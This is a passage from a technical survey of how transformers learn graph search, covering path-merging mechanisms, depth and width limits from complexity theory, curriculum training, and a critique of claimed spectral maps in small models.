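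The measure of difficulty is the lookahead. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) restates it as the number of rounds of breadth-first search until only one next node can be right. The search visits all nodes one edge from the start in the first round, all nodes two edges away in the second, and so on.

### What the training graphs let a model get away with

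Saparov and colleagues compared three ways of generating graphs. One of them, the naive distribution, arranges the nodes in a row and gives each node one to four parents to its left, most often one. It can produce any acyclic graph with at most four parents per node, but it rarely produces a hard problem, since the lookahead is typically 1 or 2.

The star distribution consists of star graphs that vary in the number and length of their branches. Deep problems are common, but the graphs are very regular. The start is always the only node without a parent, and every other node has exactly one parent, so the model never has to handle paths that merge.

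The balanced distribution draws the lookahead L uniformly. The generator builds a chain of L edges from start to goal and attaches at least one other branch of L or L + 1 edges to the start. Where there is room, it adds a chain leading into the start, so that the start can't be identified by its lack of a parent. It then adds more nodes, each with up to three parents and three children, and tends to connect them to nodes that already have many edges. Node labels are random, so they don't reveal where a node sits in the graph.

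Three models were each trained on a different distribution, and a fourth was trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads of at most 12. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on unseen graphs.

| Trained on | Naive graphs | Star graphs | Balanced, L = 5 | L = 12 | L = 14 | L = 16 | L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 99 | 81 | 26 | 40 | 51 | 50 | 49 |
| Star | 65 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
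| Balanced | 99 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Balanced, L ≤ 12 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 67 | 49 |

The accuracy of the model trained on naive graphs falls from 93 percent at lookahead 4 to 26 percent at lookahead 5, and from there on the model seems to be guessing. A graph of 41 nodes can hold up to eight branches of five edges, but only two of 14 edges or more. Choosing a branch at random would score about 25 percent at lookahead 5, averaged over the possible numbers of branches, and 50 percent at lookahead 14 or more. The model's scores are very close to both figures.

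The star-trained model does well on balanced graphs but scores only 65 percent on naive graphs, which need much less search. This is probably because naive graphs contain nodes with several parents. Its success at the largest lookaheads is also less impressive than it seems, because two branches of 20 edges use up all 41 nodes and leave a graph that is practically a star.

With balanced training, the model scored at least 96 percent on every test. After training on lookaheads of up to 12, it scored 99 percent at a lookahead of 13 and 96 percent at 14, which Saparov and colleagues count as generalisation. Its score fell to 84 percent at 15 and 67 percent at 16, and was no better than guessing from 17 on.

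### How the sets grow

Saparov and colleagues propose a mechanism they call the path-merging algorithm. Each position that holds a node stores the set of nodes reachable from that node. In every layer, all these positions update their sets in parallel. Each one attends to the position of a node at the edge of its own set and merges the set stored there into its own.

The table uses the two-branch graph with m = 8 and the goal a8 as an example. It tracks the position that holds a1 in the edge a1→a2, and the corresponding position on the other branch.

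| Layer | What the position of a1 copies | Set at a1 afterwards | Set at b1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (input) | | a1 | b1 |
| 1 | a2, from the same edge | a1, a2 | b1, b2 |
| 2 | the set at a2: a2, a3 | a1 to a3 | b1 to b3 |
| 3 | the set at a3: a3 to a5 | a1 to a5 | b1 to b5 |
| 4 | the set at a5: a5 to a8 | a1 to a8 | b1 to b8 |

After layer 4, the set at a1 contains the goal, a8, but the set at b1 does not. A later layer can then select the child of R whose set contains a8. The first copy relies on position, because the two ends of an edge are neighbours in the prompt. Later copies can match labels. For example, once the position of a1 holds a3, it can copy from another position that also holds a3.

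If every merge joins the largest sets available, the range after layer ℓ is 2^(ℓ−1) edges, or 32 after six layers. The range doubles because each layer joins sets that were built by earlier merges. By contrast, the climb that Brinkmann and colleagues described at the last position would need eight layers to get from a8 to a1, and the paths at their registers lengthen just as slowly.

The algorithm also works in reverse, with each position storing the nodes from which its own node can be reached. To find out which direction the models use, Saparov and colleagues traced the copying along the path in 100 graphs with lookahead 9. In the model trained on the full balanced range, nodes mostly copied from one edge back in layers 1 and 2, two edges back in layer 3 and four edges back in layer 4. These distances match those in the table, but in the opposite direction, and are the most direct evidence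 that the range doubles. The model trained on lookaheads up to 12 appeared to mix directions, searching backward in layers 1 and 4 and forward in layers 2 and 3. The researchers suspect that the random initial weights decide the direction.

### Rebuilding the computation from one input

Causal scrubbing requires a precise hypothesis in advance. Saparov and colleagues instead developed a method that reconstructs, for a single input, what information each position passed to which others, and only then compares the result with an algorithm.

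They first run the model normally and record its activations, attention weights and logits. Then, in the last layer, they change each attention weight of the last position, once to zero and once to the largest weight in its row. They count a weight as important if either change lowers the logit of the model's answer by more than 0.4. Raising weights matters because some heads attend strongly to every position except one, and that position carries the information. They then change the weights in the earlier layers in the same way and keep those whose change lowers the answer's logit or clearly shifts one of the important weights in the last layer.

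The researchers next determine what each important weight depends on. They replace one node label in the prompt with an unused label, or set the position code of one token to zero. They then recompute the query and key behind the weight, holding the attention patterns of earlier layers fixed. If the match between query and key changes enough, the head must be using that label or position. In the two-branch example, if relabelling a3 changes the query at the position of a1 and weakens its match with another position, the position of a1 must already contain information about a3.

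Finally, they rebuild the computation from the first layer upwards. At the input, each position contains only its own label and place. An attention operation is explainable if everything it depends on has already reached the two positions involved through other explainable operations. The reading position then contains the relevant information from both. They discard operations with no explainable route to the output, which leaves a graph of the computation for that one input.

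The method takes a lot of compute. A six-layer model has about 98,000 attention weights for a 128-token input, and the number grows with the square of the prompt length.

Saparov and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 unseen inputs per model, 100 from the naive distribution and 100 for each lookahead from 1 to 19. They counted an input as explained if, for every node on the path from start to goal, an unbroken series of merges carries that node to the last position in the last layer. The model trained on the full balanced range had 92 to 99 percent of its inputs explained, depending on the lookahead. An untrained model with random weights never had more than 5 percent explained, so the method does not detect the algorithm in just any model.

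The same results contain a harder control. At lookahead 5, the model trained on naive graphs chose the right node only 26 percent of the time, yet the method classed 88 percent of its inputs as explained. If the two samples are comparable, at least 62 percent of the inputs were classed as explained even though the model chose the wrong node. The model trained on lookaheads up to 12 shows the same pattern at lookahead 19, where 84 percent of inputs were classed as explained and 50 percent of the model's choices were correct.

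An explained input is therefore one where merges bring the nodes of the path to the last position. The model may still fail to pick the right node from them, and Saparov and colleagues do not describe how it chooses. They acknowledge that the model could also use heuristics alongside merging on some inputs. A stricter test would have disabled every operation outside the rebuilt graph and measured the remaining accuracy. For the model trained on the full balanced range, the high accuracy, the explained inputs and the doubling distances are still good evidence of merging when taken together.

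The models also merge less efficiently than they could. A merge is maximal if it joins the largest sets available at that layer, and in the model trained on the full balanced range, only 69 to 86 percent of merges were maximal. Saparov and colleagues point out that training doesn't push the model to merge more efficiently, because it has more layers than the longest search requires. They also use this to explain why the model trained on lookaheads up to 12 doesn't handle much longer ones, since a model that always merged the largest sets could search further than that.

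The explanation is plausible but incomplete. At lookahead 17, the model trained on the full range of lookaheads had 84 percent maximal merges and 98 percent accuracy. The model trained only on lookaheads up to 12 had 80 percent maximal merges and 53 percent accuracy. A four-point difference in maximal merges can hardly explain a 45-point difference in accuracy by itself. Which merges are not maximal, or how the last layers use the result, must also matter.

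### Bigger graphs and bigger models

To see how the ability scales with graph size, Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on balanced graphs with maximum sizes from 8 to 50 nodes. They used 14 sets of random initial weights for each size and counted a run as converged if it reached 99.5 percent training accuracy within 236 million examples. The share of runs that converged fell towards zero as the graphs grew.

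Too few layers can't be the reason, since eight layers of maximal merges would span 128 edges. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* that transformers learn the exact connectivity algorithm when the training graphs stay within the model's capacity. But graphs of 50 nodes should already be well within the capacity of eight layers.

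In a second experiment, Saparov and colleagues kept the graphs at 31 nodes or fewer and varied the model from 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters. Bigger models took less time to reach a plateau with the loss near 1, but they did not leave it any sooner. The result was the same when they used learned token embeddings and a modern way of encoding position in decoder-only models, the type used for most language models. They concluded that making transformers bigger will not give them robust search abilities, and that future transformers will not solve the task with standard training. They left open the possibility that much larger models, curriculum learning or architectures that reuse their layers might change this.

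The evidence that larger models don't help is weaker than the evidence that larger graphs are harder. It comes from only four runs per model size, and the paper reports that results on this task vary a lot with the initial weights. Runs that failed to converge may also have needed more training. The successful 41-node model was trained on nearly four times as many examples as the runs in the graph-size experiment, in batches four times as large.

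Another concern is that every experiment used the same optimiser, Sophia, at the same learning rate of 10⁻⁵, although the best learning rate often depends on a model's size. Independent work suggests that models struggle with big graphs under other settings too. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, trained small decoder-only models on star graphs at a learning rate 50 times as high. Several changes to the training made the task learnable, but none kept working as the number or length of the branches grew. Frydenlund also explains that the balanced task is learnable, while star graphs of one fixed size often aren't, because its mix of lengths and shapes gives the model smaller versions of the same problem to learn from.

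The models are wider than their reported hidden dimension of 16 suggests. Sixteen entries would be very little space for sets of up to 41 nodes, but Saparov and colleagues represent each position by a list of zeros with a single 1, and for 128 positions this list alone has 128 entries. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) use "hidden dimension" for extra entries appended to the token and position codes. If Saparov and colleagues use the term the same way, their vectors have close to 190 entries. Roy and Saparov also found that when a model learned one fixed graph during training, a larger model helped on grid-like graphs but not as much on graphs made of separate chains.

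### Writing the search out

A model that writes down its search doesn't have to look far ahead in a single forward pass. Saparov and colleagues tested this with depth-first search, which follows one branch until it ends and then backtracks to a node with an unvisited child. The model received the graph and the nodes visited so far, and predicted the next node. Three layers were enough at every graph size they tried, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 35 nodes, bigger models learned from fewer examples but needed far more total computation.

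Saparov and colleagues also tried selection-inference, which splits each step of a search in two. The model first selects a visited node that still has an unvisited child, and then names such a child. Four-layer models had the same difficulty with larger graphs, and again more parameters did not help. Surprisingly, the paper's appendix reports that the models did well at selecting a node and badly at naming its child. Naming a child requires no lookahead, since the model only has to find an edge from the given node to an unvisited one. The difficulty of large graphs therefore cannot be due only to long searches.

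Experiments on large language models suggest the same. Rameshkumar and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, including reasoning models that write long chains of thought, on graphs with lookaheads of up to 800. The share of complete, correct paths dropped abruptly, typically at lookaheads between 100 and 200. But the models also failed on long chains without branches, where there is nothing to search. All the models were almost perfect when the prompt listed the edges of such a chain in the right order. The researchers also read the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 in 20 cases where it had wrongly concluded that no path existed. In 15 of them, it had overlooked a necessary edge that it had stated earlier. Much of the difficulty seems to be finding the right edge in a long, shuffled list.

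Depth-first search has an additional difficulty. Before leaving a node with k children, the model must check that it has visited all k, but the records of those visits are spread across the whole trace. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem scattered retrieval. If the model retrieves each visit correctly with probability r, it retrieves all k correctly with probability about rᵏ, and accuracy on trees with one root and k leaves fell roughly this way as k grew. When each step of the trace listed the children already visited, depth-first search became as easy to learn as breadth-first search. Scattered retrieval may therefore explain the earlier failures, but Phua and colleagues used a different input format, so their result doesn't establish this.

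*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) shows by construction that two layers are enough for a transformer to perform depth-first search on any directed graph up to a chosen size. The first layer copies the preceding token to each position. In the second, one head scores unvisited children and another gives a lower score to the node to return to, so the model backtracks only when no unvisited child is left. The paper also proves that training can find the second layer's matching weights, given carefully chosen data and a first layer fixed in advance. In its experiment, a model trained on relabelled copies of a single 16-node graph learned to choose valid steps on 300 random graphs of the same size. Ordinary training has to find both layers at once without such help, and the models of Saparov and colleagues had difficulty with this.

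### Curricula and pretrained models

The main revision came from Saparov's own group. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) used a curriculum that began with short lookaheads and moved on to longer ones once the model had mastered them. The model received rules in English and had to name the next step of a proof in a single forward pass. Qwen3-0.6B, a pretrained 600-million-parameter language model, reached 98 percent accuracy on problems with lookaheads of up to 256. Without the curriculum it stayed at about 45 percent. Consistent with this, *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training on trees of depth 1 and then depth 2 can be enough to learn depth-first search on deeper trees.

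The curriculum explains only part of the improvement. Qwen3-0.6B also reached 98 percent without it for lookaheads of up to 128, using up to 2.3 times as much compute. Pretraining made a large difference too. With the same curriculum and amount of compute, Pythia-1.4B reached a lookahead of 63 from pretrained weights and only 23 from random ones. Training from scratch, as Saparov and colleagues had done, therefore still gave a fairly short range.

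Their conclusion about size holds up less well. Huang and colleagues fitted curves to the progress of three pretrained Pythia models and estimated the lookahead at which each would level off. The estimates were 51 for the 410-million-parameter model, 82 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 235 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. These are extrapolations, and they come from problems whose longest searches had only two branches. When the researchers allowed four branches, Qwen3-0.6B reached a lookahead of only 64 on the same budget, instead of 128. Still, bigger models clearly did better here, which the earlier experiments had given no reason to expect.

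Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers, so it could not handle a lookahead of 256 by following one edge per layer. Some form of merging would explain how it handles that lookahead, but accuracy alone cannot show that the model learned to do this.

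## How far a given number of layers can reach

Whether 28 layers are plenty or far too few for a lookahead of 256 depends on how much distance each layer can add. In the tree model of Brinkmann and colleagues, each layer adds one edge. In the models of Saparov and colleagues, the range can double with each layer, and Ye and colleagues prove that it can triple in a simplified transformer. These rates can all be right because they apply to different ways of storing and matching information.

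A model that fails at distance 10 may have learned badly, so an exact depth limit has to hold for every possible setting of the weights. For connectivity, Ye and colleagues define a model's capacity as the largest diameter d for which the model, with some choice of weights, can answer every question correctly on every graph of diameter at most d. They define the diameter of a graph with separate pieces as the largest diameter among those pieces. Establishing a capacity requires finding weights that work up to d and proving that no weights work beyond it. Analyzing a trained model can't supply that proof, because it shows only what one setting of the weights does.

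### What one attention step can add

An attention head extends a path by matching its query with a key and copying that key's value. Suppose the query lists nodes up to q edges from node i, and the key and value belong to node j and list nodes up to k and v edges from it, respectively. If the query and key share a node, j is at most q + k edges from i, and copying the value gives i information about nodes up to q + k + v edges away. The growth rates differ because the mechanisms use different values of q, k and v. In the table, r is the range so far.

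| What a position stores | Query | Key | Value | New range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pointer to the latest node on a path | r | 0 | 1 | r + 1 |
| A set, matched with single node labels | r | 0 | r | 2r |
| A set, matched with other sets | r | r | r | 3r |

Suppose an undirected chain has nodes numbered 0 to 10, and every position already stores all nodes within three edges, so node 0 stores 0 to 3. A pointer at node 3 can be used to look up one more edge, which extends the range to node 4. Matching the label 3 and copying the set stored at that node (0 to 6) extends the range to node 6. Matching whole sets extends it to node 9, because the set at node 6 (3 to 9) shares node 3 with the set at node 0.

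In a directed graph, an overlap doesn't prove that a path leads from one node to the other, since nodes 0 and 6 might both lead to 3 without any path from 0 to 6. To triple its range on such a graph, a model would have to store two sets at every position, the nodes reachable from it and the nodes that lead to it, so that it could match the nodes reachable from 0 with those that lead to 6. The copying distances that Saparov and colleagues traced fit doubling.

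### Tripling in the disentangled transformer

The capacity theorem concerns the disentangled transformer, which has no MLPs and in which each layer appends its output to the residual stream instead of adding it. The graph is undirected, and its adjacency matrix A has A_ij = 1 if i = j or an edge joins i and j, and 0 otherwise. Each token stands for one node and its input is that node's row of A, so the model doesn't have to assemble edges from a shuffled list.

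The (i, j) entry of A^k, where A is the adjacency matrix, counts the walks of k steps from i to j. Every node has an edge to itself, so a walk can stay in place for a step. The entry is therefore positive exactly when i and j are at most k edges apart.

For a graph of n nodes, the input is h₀ = [I, A], the identity matrix and A side by side. Layer ℓ then computes

$$h_\ell = \left[h_{\ell-1},\ \tfrac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(h_{\ell-1} W_\ell\, h_{\ell-1}^{\top}\right) h_{\ell-1}\right],$$

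where W_ℓ contains the layer's weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

If every weight matrix is the identity, one can work out the first layer by hand. The attention scores are h₀h₀ᵀ = I + A², because A is symmetric. The ReLU has no effect, since no entry is negative. Multiplying the scores by h₀ gives

$$[\,I + A^2,\ A + A^3\,],$$

apart from the factor 1/n. The highest power has risen from A to A³, with one factor of A each from the query, the key and the value. In general, a block that contains A^m produces A^m · A^m · A^m = A^(3m) in the next layer, so L layers produce a power of 3^L. The output adds all the blocks together, and its entry for two nodes is positive exactly when they are at most 3^L edges apart. Two layers can therefore handle every graph of diameter up to 9, and three layers every graph of diameter up to 27.

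For the upper bound, Ye and colleagues assume that no weight is negative and prove that every such model fails on some graph of diameter 3^L + 1. The key question in the proof is whether the attention scores ever link two nodes with no path between them.

Suppose the model forms a false link between two unconnected nodes on some graph. That link depends on at most 4 · 3^(L−1) nodes, and without negative weights, later parts of the model cannot cancel it. One can therefore keep the nodes and edges that produce the link and arrange other nodes into a separate chain of 3^L + 1 edges. On the resulting graph, the model wrongly reports that the two nodes are connected.

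If the scores never make a false link, each column of the hidden state belongs to one node, and information about that node can spread only through matches on shared nodes. The distance it travels can at most triple in each layer, by the same sum of query, key and value as before, so a model with L layers misses any connected pair that is 3^L + 1 edges apart.

The 3^L limit has not been proven for ordinary transformers, because they have negative weights and MLPs, but it still appeared in experiments that left the weights unconstrained. Ye and colleagues trained a two-layer disentangled transformer on random graphs of 24 nodes and a three-layer one on random graphs of 64 nodes. The two-layer model was at least 99 percent accurate on pairs up to 9 edges apart, and the three-layer model on pairs up to 27 edges apart. Each was unreliable beyond its range. A standard two-layer transformer also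 reached its limit at 9 edges.

Such long distances are rare in random graphs, so models get little training on them, which could itself cause a drop in performance at some distance. It less easily explains why the drop came at exactly the predicted distance in both models. However, a model can also fail at distances within its capacity. Standard two-layer models trained on random graphs of unrestricted diameter failed on pairs of ten-node chains, where no distance exceeds 9, because training had favoured a shortcut.

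### From an edge list to the next node

A model that must name the next node from a shuffled edge list needs some of its layers for work other than looking ahead. Ma and Sojoudi construct weights for this task on directed graphs. With k ≥ 3 layers, their model has a look-ahead horizon of 1 + 2^(k−3) edges.

Layer 1 combines the two nodes of each edge and copies the goal to every position. For each edge, layer 2 gathers the nodes one step from its source and one step from its target. Each of the next k − 3 layers doubles the radius of these sets by matching the nodes in a set with single source labels, as in the middle row of the table above. The last layer picks an unvisited child of the current node that has the goal within range. The sets extend 2^(k−3) edges from the child, so the total reach from the current node is 2^(k−3) + 1 edges. If no child qualifies, the model uses ordinary depth-first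 search.

| Layers | One edge per layer: L − 1 | Doubling: 2^(L−1) | Edge list to next node: 1 + 2^(L−3) | Disentangled transformer: 3^L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 27 |
| 6 | 5 | 32 | 9 | 729 |
| 8 | 7 | 128 | 33 | 6,561 |
| 11 | 10 | 1,024 | 257 | 177,147 |

By this count, 11 layers would cover the lookahead of 256 that Qwen3-0.6B reached with 28 layers. The comparison is loose because Qwen3 uses a causal attention mask and the construction does not.

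Even with a long horizon, the model may not take the shortest path. The last layer tests whether each child can reach the goal within the horizon, but it doesn't compare the children that pass. Suppose u has edges to v and to the goal g, and v also has an edge to g. With a horizon of 2, both v and g pass. If v comes first in the model's fixed order, the model takes two steps to reach g instead of one.

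Ma and Sojoudi therefore calculate the worst-case efficiency only for a stronger rule, which always picks the child closest to the goal. They don't claim that their construction follows this rule. Even this rule can waste many moves when the goal is one edge beyond the horizon. With a horizon of 9 and 100 reachable nodes, their formula gives up to 188 moves to reach a goal 10 edges away, because the search may first go down a dead-end chain of 89 nodes and back.

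### Why no fixed depth covers every size

Each of these mechanisms has a finite range at a fixed depth, but an undiscovered mechanism might not. An argument from complexity theory applies to every possible mechanism. It relies on one premise about transformers, one about graphs, and a third that is still a conjecture.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* takes from earlier work the premise that transformers with a fixed number of layers and limited precision can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a number of gates at most polynomial in the input length. The circuits can use AND, OR and NOT gates, as well as threshold gates, which check whether at least a given number of their inputs are on. Limited precision means that the number of bits in each stored value grows only with the logarithm of the input length. At this precision,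 threshold gates can do the sums and comparisons in attention, so each transformer layer corresponds to a fixed number of circuit layers.

The premise that reachability in directed graphs is complete for the class NL is a textbook result. NL contains the yes-or-no problems that a machine can solve by guessing, using memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input length. That is enough memory for a few node labels and a step counter, but not for a list of visited nodes. To solve reachability, the machine stores its current node, guesses an outgoing edge at every step, and answers yes if it reaches the goal.

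"Complete" means that every problem in NL can be translated into reachability. If each state of the machine is a node and each move is an edge, the machine can answer yes exactly when a path leads from its initial state to an accepting one. TC⁰ circuits can do this translation, so if a fixed-depth transformer could solve reachability on graphs of every size, TC⁰ would contain all of NL. The two classes would then be equal, because NL already contains TC⁰.

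The conjecture that TC⁰ and NL differ appears to be still unproved in early December 2026, but this is worth checking because AI systems are now settling old questions in complexity theory. In October, OpenAI released a proof that randomness adds no power to machines with logarithmic memory (Fortnow, *Open No More*, 2026). In November, Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, a result about circuits that build polynomials by addition and multiplication. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) ranks it as the year's most important result in the field so far. Neither result separates TC⁰ from NL.

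The argument for undirected graphs and trees relies on a slightly different conjecture, that TC⁰ differs from L. L is the class of problems that a machine can solve with the same small memory and no guessing, and reachability in undirected graphs and trees is complete for it. Since L is part of NL, this assumption is stronger than the assumption that TC⁰ differs from NL. If it holds, no fixed number of layers can find paths in trees of every depth, even though a machine can find them without making any choices, by starting at the goal and moving from parent to parent.

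### Letting depth grow with the graph

The argument does not apply if the number of layers grows with the graph, and the growth can be slow. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* proves that a single set of weights solves connectivity for graphs of every size if a block of middle layers runs about log n times. In ordinary models, 32 layers are therefore enough for every graph of up to 128 nodes, and 80 layers are enough for every graph of up to 2.1 billion nodes.

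These two figures fit a rule of 18 layers of overhead plus two for each doubling of the graph. They are guarantees for one construction, not limits, so a better one could do more with 32 layers. The proof also assumes an idealised form of attention that splits its weight equally among the best matches and gives none to anything else.

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) relates the depth of a transformer to the number of rounds in a massively parallel computation, where many machines with limited memory work separately and exchange messages between rounds. A related paper by Sanford and other colleagues, which Ma and Sojoudi summarise, finds that logarithmic depth is necessary and sufficient for connectivity.

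### Paying with width instead

Extra width is a poor substitute for missing layers. A fixed-depth transformer whose width grows polynomially with the input length still corresponds to a circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size, so it stays within TC⁰. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* therefore concludes that the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial for such a model to solve problems outside TC⁰.

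At very small depths, Ma and Sojoudi prove a trade-off between depth and size without relying on a conjecture. The task is a single lookup, in which the model is given a node and must name the target of the one edge that starts there. They measure size as the number of heads times the width times the bits of precision, which is the amount of information that one attention layer can deliver to one position. On dense graphs with N nodes, a single layer needs a size that grows as N², while N log N is enough for two layers.

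The gap arises for much the same reason that an induction head needs two layers. In a one-layer model, the position of an edge's target has no information about that edge's source, so the last position must receive information about all the targets at once.

Merging can require very long vectors or very large values. The disentangled transformer's vectors double in length with every layer. In Ma and Sojoudi's construction, the width stays proportional to the number of nodes, but the stored values become very large because each set records a count for every node, when a yes or no would be enough. For six layers and 41 nodes, their bound on these counts is about 10²⁵, and the number of bits in the bound roughly doubles with each further layer. A trained model might avoid such large values by using its MLPs to turn the counts back into yes or no.

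### Particular graphs and trained models

The TC⁰ argument cannot be used to calculate how many layers a model needs for a graph of a particular size. It applies to one fixed model given ever larger inputs, whereas every real model has a maximum prompt length. For graphs up to any given size, some shallow but enormous model can answer every question correctly, for example by storing the answer for each possible graph.

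Under these bounds, a model also fails if it gets a single graph wrong. Random graphs with many edges tend to have small diameters, so a shallow model can be right about nearly all of them. It may still fail on a long unbranched chain with the same number of nodes, where the path can be longer than its layers can follow.

A model with enough layers for a task may still fail to learn it in training, and the evidence varies with the task. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* reports that the depth at which training succeeded on regular languages closely matched the theory. Regular languages are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. On graph search, the models of Saparov and colleagues often failed to learn despite having enough layers.

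## Choosing steps by a learned map of distances

Backward chaining and set merging both follow edges, so each layer can extend the search by only a limited distance. A model could avoid this limit by placing the nodes on a map, where nodes a few edges apart have similar coordinates and distant nodes have different ones. It would then choose the neighbour of the current node closest to the goal on the map. One comparison would be enough to choose the step, however far away the goal is, as long as the model already has the map or can build it from the prompt.

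In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) report finding such a map in two-layer transformers. They trained the models to write out a shortest path between two nodes of a connected, undirected graph with 3 to 10 nodes. They set aside 20 percent of the roughly 12 million structurally different graphs of this kind for testing, then drew about a million training problems and 500,000 test problems, shuffling the edges and relabelling the nodes each time. The two-layer model reached 99.42 percent accuracy on the unseen graphs, but one-layer models could not learn the task.

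Some of the paths have nine edges, but a ten-node graph can hardly require a lookahead of more than four or five. Even that is too far for two layers that climb one edge at a time.

### Coordinates for edges

The map gives coordinates to edges rather than nodes, and comes from the line graph. The line graph has one node for every edge of the original graph, and joins two nodes if the original edges share an end. For example, if we ignore edge directions, the two-branch graph with m = 2 is a chain of five nodes, b2–b1–R–a1–a2. Its four edges also form a chain in the line graph, because each edge shares an end with the next.

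The Laplacian of a graph is the matrix D − A. Here A has a 1 for every pair of joined nodes and 0 elsewhere, and D has each node's number of neighbours, its degree, on the diagonal. Cohen and colleagues use a normalised version, which keeps nodes of high degree from dominating. It has 1 on the diagonal and −1/√(dᵢdⱼ) where nodes i and j are joined, with dᵢ and dⱼ as their degrees. The four nodes of the example's line graph have degrees 1, 2, 2 and 1, which gives

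$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.71 & 0 & 0\\ -0.71 & 1 & -0.5 & 0\\ 0 & -0.5 & 1 & -0.71\\ 0 & 0 & -0.71 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only scales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. The eigenvalues here are 0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues tend to change little between neighbouring nodes, which makes them useful as coordinates. The eigenvector for 0 depends only on the nodes' degrees, so the first useful one is the eigenvector for 0.5, called the Fiedler vector.

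| Edge | b2–b1 | b1–R | R–a1 | a1–a2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | 0.58 | 0.41 | −0.41 | −0.58 |

The eigenvectors for the k smallest non-zero eigenvalues together give each edge k coordinates, its spectral embedding. Cohen and colleagues built a path-finding algorithm on it, Spectral Line Navigation, which repeats three steps until it reaches the target:

1. Collect the edges at the current node and the edges at the target.
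2. Measure the distance on the map between each edge at the current node and each edge at the target.
3. Find the closest pair and move along its edge at the current node.

To get from R to a2, the algorithm compares R's two edges with a1–a2, the only edge at the target. R–a1 is 0.17 away from that edge and R–b1 is 0.99 away, so the algorithm moves to a1.

The algorithm sometimes needs more than one coordinate. The line graph of a five-node ring is also a five-node ring, and two eigenvectors share the smallest non-zero eigenvalue. Together they place the five edges at the corners of a regular pentagon, and the algorithm chooses correctly. Using only one of them flattens the pentagon onto a line, which can put two edges that don't touch in the same spot. The algorithm may then start along a three-edge route to a node that is only two edges away.

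Spectral Line Navigation was 99.32 percent accurate on the test set. The Fiedler vector was enough for roughly 80 percent of the graphs, and the rest needed more coordinates.

### The signs of a map inside the model

In the prompt, a marker token follows each edge. Cohen and colleagues recorded the residual stream at these markers after the first layer and reduced it to a few coordinates with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which vectors vary most. They compared the model's distances between edges with those in the spectral embedding. Because the causal mask hides later edges from earlier markers, they averaged the model's distances over 100 reshuffled and relabelled versions of each graph.

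The two sets of distances matched closely. Over 10,000 problems, their cosine similarity (maximum 1) peaked at 0.928 for the model with one head per layer, 0.907 with two, 0.909 with four and 0.826 with eight. For the four-head model, the Pearson correlation was 0.92.

The second layer contains heads whose behavior is consistent with the first step of the algorithm. One attends to the markers of edges at the current node, and another to the markers of edges at the target. In the four-head model, these edges received about 25 times as much attention as other edges, but in the two-head model only two to three times as much. The head for the current node also attended less to the edge the path had just used, which may keep the model from turning back.

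The order in which the model learned paths is also consistent with a map of distances. It first learned paths of a single edge and then improved on all longer paths at the same time, whereas a mechanism that adds one edge at a time should master short paths before long ones.

### Whether the model runs this algorithm

The evidence is too weak to support Cohen and colleagues' claim that these findings allow a complete interpretation of the model's algorithm. The similar accuracy is little evidence that the model uses the proposed algorithm, because any correct shortest-path algorithm would score close to 100 percent. A better test would be whether the two make the same mistakes, or pick the same path when several are equally short, but the paper reports neither comparison.

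The figure of 99.32 percent may also overstate how well the algorithm works. The paper describes the number of coordinates for each graph as the number needed to find the shortest path. If the researchers added coordinates until the path was right, the figure means only that some number of coordinates works for nearly every problem. An algorithm solving a new problem could not use the correct path to decide when to stop adding coordinates.

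The correlation has a simpler possible explanation. Suppose the first layer only copies an edge's two nodes to its marker, much as in the tree model of Brinkmann and colleagues. If the nodes have perpendicular vectors of length 1, the inner product of two edges' vectors is 1 if they share a node and 0 if they don't. For all edges together, these inner products form the matrix

$$B^\top B = 2I + A_L,$$

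where each column of B marks the two ends of an edge, and A_L is the adjacency matrix of the line graph. Principal component analysis extracts the main eigenvectors of this matrix after centring the data. For the five-node chain, the first one is (0.60, 0.37, −0.37, −0.60), almost the same as the Fiedler vector in the table. The spectral pattern could therefore come from the researchers' analysis of copied edges, without the model having computed any distances.

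Spectral coordinates would also be hard to compute in the first layer because they depend on the whole graph, which is why *Depth-Width tradeoffs in Algorithmic Reasoning of Graph Tasks with Transformers* (2025) contrasts them with adjacency inputs. Before the first layer, a marker contains no information about its edge, so its query cannot match other edges that share a node with it. The marker can only take in a general blend of the earlier tokens. Copying alone can't be the full explanation either, because it would not be enough to solve the harder problems. The model must compute something more, and the correlation doesn't show what.

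Cohen and colleagues tested their prediction that the vectors must have more entries than the graph has edges, because the line graph's Laplacian has one row per edge. A graph with ten nodes can have up to 45 edges. Models with 64 entries learned the task, but a model with 32 did not. With 32 entries, a model could still learn graphs of up to 15 or 25 edges, but not of up to 35. This supports the idea that the vectors have limited room for edges. However, any mechanism that has to keep all the edges distinct could run into a similar limit, so the result isn't specific evidence for a spectral map. A spectral map would seem to need less space, because four coordinates gave the best match in three of the four models.

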